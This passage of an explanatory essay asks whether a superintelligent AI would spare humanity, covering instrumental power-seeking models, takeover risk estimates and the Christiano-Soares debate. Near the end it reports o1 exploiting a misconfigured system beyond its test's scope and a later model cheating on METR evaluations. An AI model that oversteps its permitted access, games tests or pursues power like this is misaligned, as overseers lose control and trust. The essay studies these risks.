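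The comparison with AI is imperfect. Epidemics had killed much of the Native population and weakened its bargaining position, a factor that no model of trade includes. The settlers were also the same species as the people they displaced, and some objected to what their government was doing. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, although the Lakota had no military means of forcing payment. A superintelligence would honour such a debt only if its goals gave it a reason to.

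## What goals would lead it to keep humans it does not need?

If a superintelligence can take whatever people have and do their work more cheaply, whether they survive depends on its goals. Even a goal that sounds harmless could give it a use for the land, energy and materials that people need.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps the agent reach other goals. Suppose one AI wants to prove a theorem, another wants to cure cancer and a third wants to make paperclips. All three could use more computers, electricity and raw materials, and all three would fail if somebody switched them off or changed their goals before they finished. People could therefore predict part of what such an AI would do without knowing which of the three goals it had.

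The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives some examples. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers to speed up its search. An AI trying to cure cancer might kidnap people for its experiments. Nobody can foresee the details of such plans, but the outcome can still be predictable, just as someone playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without foreseeing its moves.

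### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and acts in each one, which changes the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total value. If it values every possible state of a region equally, it is indifferent to that region.

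Some plans return all the resources they use and produce extra ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch". They prove that if an indifferent agent can get a cheap lunch from a region, and the extra resources let it do better elsewhere, all its best plans take something from that region.

Caring about the region protects it only up to a point. Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without outside resources, and *V* what it can achieve there with resources from the region. Let *c* be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and the worst that could happen to the region. The agent is certain to take something if

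V > u + c

The paper's simplest universe consists of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may value them more in some regions than in others.

Suppose an AI and a group of people each have a region of ten bits. The AI's region starts as all 0s, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the AI. The people's region holds six 1s and four 0s, arranged the way they like. If the AI stays out of the people's region, it can burn five of its own 0s and turn the other five into 1s, for a total of 5. An AI indifferent to the people would burn all ten of their bits instead, because it could then turn all ten of its own into 1s, for a total of 10.

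Now suppose the AI also values each 1 in the people's region, at an amount *w*.

| Value of each 1 in the people's region (*w*) | 1s in the AI's region at the end | What happens to the people's region |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10 | The AI burns all ten bits |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 7 | It keeps the six 1s and burns the four 0s |
| Above 1 | 3 | It turns all ten bits into 1s |

The first threshold matches the formula. Here *u* is 5, *V* is 10 and *c* is 10*w*, so the AI is certain to take something while *w* is below 0.5. But people don't get what they want in any row of the table, because they liked their four 0s and the AI either burns those 0s or turns them into 1s. An AI that valued the region highly would rebuild it to its own taste.

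Like the AI in Thompson's games, the agent trades with people only while trade brings it more than taking does. It also does not leave people alone just because there is more energy elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would have no reason to compete with us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could use both the asteroids and the Earth, so it would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living things. People already collect some of this energy at a profit, so a superintelligence probably could too.

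### How much does the model predict?

The theorems are about an agent that maximises a fixed total in a simplified universe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much remains true when we assume almost nothing about the agent's goals or surroundings. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to make them more likely. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick one option over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more.

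Real choices are rarely that simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. In one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent chooses between two kinds. If there are four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the rest at a sixth each. An agent that would be content with every outcome but one should choose the first option, which guarantees it a outcome it is content with, whereas the second gives it a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants a single outcome should choose the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

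Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power to get an outcome depends on others' inability to prevent it.

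Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome wouldn't have to choose between kinds of power, so almost any goal would give it a reason to seek that much power, unless trying would seriously harm the goal or the agent was already likely to achieve it. His criticism therefore weakens predictions about AIs that have many rivals much more than predictions about a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

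Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an agent can have a use for power without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He finds it plausible that an AI with no concern for humanity would treat us badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. But we can't infer from this what an AI with some concern for humanity would do.

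He also points out that the model takes the value of the human region as given, so designers could make it high. That might not be enough, because the table shows that a high value on the wrong thing also ruins the region. Developers also don't set such a value directly when they train current AIs. They reward behaviour, and Thorstad notes that what an AI learns to pursue may differ from what its training rewarded.

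His other suggestions address the problem more directly. An AI could multiply a plan's value by the estimated probability that people would not consider the plan catastrophic. Suppose one plan is worth 1,000 to the AI and has a probability of 5%, and another is worth 200 and has a probability of 95%. Their adjusted values are 50 and 190, so the AI chooses the second. If the first plan were worth 10,000, its adjusted value would be 500 and the AI would choose it instead. Thorstad's stricter version has the AI reject any plan below a minimum probability, however valuable the plan is. Either rule would be valuable, but engineers don't know how to make a superintelligence follow it.

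He also suggests making the AI averse to risk. The philosopher Will MacAskill supports a similar idea in an interview with Wiblin, and would also pay AIs for their work. Suppose an AI can accept 1% of the world's resources or attempt a takeover that would give it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. A risk-neutral AI attempts the takeover if its chance of success is above 1%. An AI that values resources by their square root gets 0.1 from the safe offer and 1 from owning everything, so it attempts the takeover only if its chance is above 10%. This could make a large difference while AIs are unsure of winning, but a superintelligence with a 95% chance of success would have to be far more averse to risk to accept the offer.

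### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky has put a number on how little the Earth would cost an AI that could collect all the Sun's energy. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave a gap so that light still reached the Earth. The Earth's share of the light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit. With an Earth radius *r* of 6,400 km and a distance *d* of 150 million km, that is

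πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

He compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, which Arnault won't send you just because he can afford it. Similarly, an AI that was indifferent to people wouldn't leave the gap just because it would lose only a little energy for its own projects.

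Several readers replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which is less than a thousandth of his fortune but over a million times $77. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that he gives almost entirely because he wants to help rather than because he is rich.

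He is right about an indifferent AI, but the estimate also shows how little an AI would have to care about humans to keep them. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so even a tiny share is a lot of power. Growing one person's food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight, by the estimate in the discussion of wages.

| Share of the Sun's output left for people | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| One millionth | About 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
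| One billionth | About twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| One trillionth | About 1/450 of that sunlight, but over four times the minimum for feeding everyone alive |

An AI that gave people a billionth of its energy could leave the Earth as it is. If it gave them only a trillionth, it could still keep everyone alive, but probably in artificial surroundings.

Keeping humans alive would require an AI to give up more than sunlight, and the other sacrifices may be larger. In its early years, an AI would build its factories from the Earth's materials, and their waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable. To keep humans alive, it would have to build more slowly or shelter billions of people while its resources were still small. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival might find that air and food cost much more on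 a dismantled Earth.

### Would it care slightly?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Soares argued about this in 2023 in the comments on Soares's posts. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, one of those posts, Soares points out that plenty of horses are still alive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked people in the same way might keep them too. But it would have to like them more than anything else it could make from the same matter, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to build an AI like that.

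Christiano thinks a much weaker attachment could be enough. Most people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can offer them nothing in return. People kill cows when it serves some purpose, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He estimates that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources protecting whatever weak creatures happened to exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth.

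He gives several reasons why AIs might end up with a little kindness. If an AI has a messy collection of preferences, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. A preference that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources would hardly hold the AI back in training or competition, so there would be little pressure to remove it. AIs also learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for treating people well.

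Soares doesn't rule out slight care. His main objection is that most of the many ways to care about weaker creatures wouldn't give people a future they liked. For instance, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the results. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares suspects that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would try to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship, not just give them what they asked for.

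Christiano replied that helping someone without killing them isn't such a narrow target. People who wanted to help a weaker species, and could talk to it, would learn that it didn't want to die and would try something else. They could also leave it alone. Soares worried less about an AI that ignored objections than about one that changed people gradually, because they might agree to each step and still become something they would have rejected at the start.

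Dogs are some evidence for both views. People spend a great deal on dogs they don't need, as Christiano would expect. But owners who love their dogs also like the look of flat faces, so people have bred some dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, which a dog wouldn't choose.

Even a sincere preference doesn't guarantee people a share of the resources. Let *x* be the share that goes to people and *k* the small weight that the AI gives them. If every unit of energy is as useful to the AI as the last, it maximises

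(1 − k)(1 − x) + kx

and does best by giving people nothing whenever *k* is below a half. If extra energy matters less the more there is already, it might maximise

(1 − k) ln(1 − x) + k ln x

instead, and then the best share for people is exactly *k*. A weight of one in a billion would get people either a billionth of the Sun's output or nothing, depending on the shape of the AI's preferences. Christiano avoids this problem by measuring kindness directly as a share of resources, but an AI with a faint liking for people might not have any kindness in his sense.

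Neither Christiano nor Soares expected a good outcome. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because war or rapid industrialisation could kill them even if the AI cared a little about them. Soares thought people would end up dead, but was unsure whether he would put the probability above 90%. He said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and alter them rather than kill them.

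Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes a position between them. It expects a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill a large fraction of people but considers literal extinction unlikely, and it warns that the subject is very speculative. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares have since answered the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't 95% nice, because its reasons may have nothing to do with kindness.

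Christiano is more convincing on whether AIs might come to care slightly about humans. A single example of a kind species is weak evidence, but it is enough that we shouldn't be nearly certain AIs would have no such care. Soares makes the better argument about how much slight care would be worth to us. Together, their arguments make survival more likely than the argument from indifference suggests, though people might survive in a form or a place they wouldn't have chosen.

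An AI with no use for people would at least have no reason to exploit them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something valuable from them. A mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humans, so if it kept them at all, it would need few extra resources to let them live well. People would still have no say in how the rest of the universe was run.

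### Curiosity, maternal instinct and moral insight

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that a truly curious AI would want to keep humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* They doubt that a superintelligence would need anything like curiosity, since a chess program can win without wanting to, and an AI could likewise learn about the world without finding it fascinating. They add that even a curious AI could use the matter in our bodies to make minds it found more interesting than ours.

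An AI might also value humans as part of its own history, but a detailed record could satisfy that interest, just as a museum can keep a specimen without keeping the species alive. If the AI did need living subjects, they might suffer, as Yampolskiy's remark about curiosity and pain suggests, since curiosity alone would give people no reason to expect that being studied would be pleasant.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that developers should give AIs something like a maternal instinct. He argued that a mother with her baby is the only good example we have of a more intelligent being influenced by a less intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

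The example shows that intelligence doesn't have to destroy care for the weak. But evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, in animals whose genes survived only if their young did. An AI has no such history, so Hinton's idea is a proposal for what to build, not a reason to expect AIs to turn out this way. Building such an AI would also leave people with less control than it seems. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. She expects it to take over those decisions when it grows up, whereas people might never catch up with the AI.

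Others hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself that it ought to treat people well. The AI researcher Mark Waser called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", arguing that cooperation and trade help almost any agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this argument only for machines that aren't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

A more ambitious version holds that there are moral truths and that a superintelligence would discover them as it discovers truths in mathematics. Thorstad is right that nobody can assume it would fail to understand morality, because existing AIs already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. But understanding morality is different from caring about it. A good con artist knows that fraud is wrong and knows what will make his victims trust him, but defrauds them anyway. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis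 holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers disagree, and think that anyone who truly recognises an obligation must feel some pull to act on it.

If those philosophers are right, a superintelligence might be moral, but that wouldn't necessarily save us. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more happiness from any resource than people do that a rule of maximising total happiness would give it everything. An AI that accepted such a rule might replace humanity with happier minds and consider this its duty. Moral insight would protect people only if a true morality exists, motivates the AI and favours letting existing people live, and each of these is open to serious doubt.

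Some readers who responded to Yudkowsky suggested a more self-interested motive. An AI might one day meet others from distant civilisations, and they might not trust it if it had killed the people who made it. Sparing humanity would take few resources and would show that it is loyal to those who helped it. But the AI would be guessing about strangers it might never meet, and some of them might admire it more for killing its makers. This motive could be enough to sway an otherwise undecided AI, but it is too uncertain to be a strong reason by itself.

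### What current models tell us

The behaviour of today's models is better evidence about how they pursue tasks than about what they ultimately want. Yudkowsky describes a security test in which OpenAI asked o1 to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting, so o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. He argues that training on increasingly hard problems makes AIs this persistent, because those that give up solve fewer.

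That was in 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests in June 2026 suggests that the behavior has persisted through several generations of models. In both cases, the model used whatever access it could get to reach a goal somebody had given it, which fits the prediction that access is useful for many goals. But cheating on a test is very different from wanting to control a power grid, and neither model had to choose between its task and anybody's life.

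Good behaviour is equally hard to extrapolate from. A model that refuses to help with a crime may care about the victims, or it may have learned that developers reward refusals. Both motives produce the same behaviour until the model can act without anyone correcting it, which a superintelligence could do for the first time. Evidence about a model's motives would have to come from its internal workings, or from situations where it had a real opportunity to do harm and believed nobody was watching.

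### If the AI is aligned

If engineers succeed in building a superintelligence that wants for people what they want for themselves, the energy needed to keep humans alive would hardly matter. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

An AI with the goal of helping humans would not need to merge with them. It could cure diseases and run power stations by itself, and it might act alone because the slow human part of a hybrid would delay the help.

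People could still merge if they wanted to. Some might hope to understand the AI's reasoning from the inside, think faster, or escape an ageing body. The AI could solve the engineering problems that limit today's implants. It could also remove much of the pressure to merge, because people who didn't merge wouldn't have to compete for a living against those who did. The decision would be much freer than in Phoenix's forecast, in which people get implants to avoid falling behind.

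The AI would still face hard questions about what counts as helping. Suppose a woman asks for an implant that improves her memory. A year later she asks for faster reasoning, and ten years later the person she has become asks the AI to switch off her remaining brain tissue. She agreed to every step, but at the start she might have been horrified by the last one. Soares's worry about gradual change therefore applies even if the AI doesn't want to steer her. A careful AI might keep early changes reversible and show her beforehand what became of people who made the same changes. But it couldn't avoid influencing her, since she would probably take its advice.

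People would also disagree. Torres would object to uploading even if it worked perfectly, while Kurzweil would object to a ban on it. An AI that matched one person's preferences exactly would have to act against someone else's. MacAskill argues that we shouldn't aim at a particular utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be. On that view, an aligned AI would let some communities merge and others refuse, and would protect each from the other.

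Even then, people might have little influence over anything beyond their own lives. One of Yudkowsky's commenters says that under superintelligences we would be "pets at best", free in our private affairs but irrelevant to the course of civilisation. Whether that is a loss depends on how much people value making decisions themselves. If they value it highly, an aligned AI could leave some decisions to them even when it would decide better.
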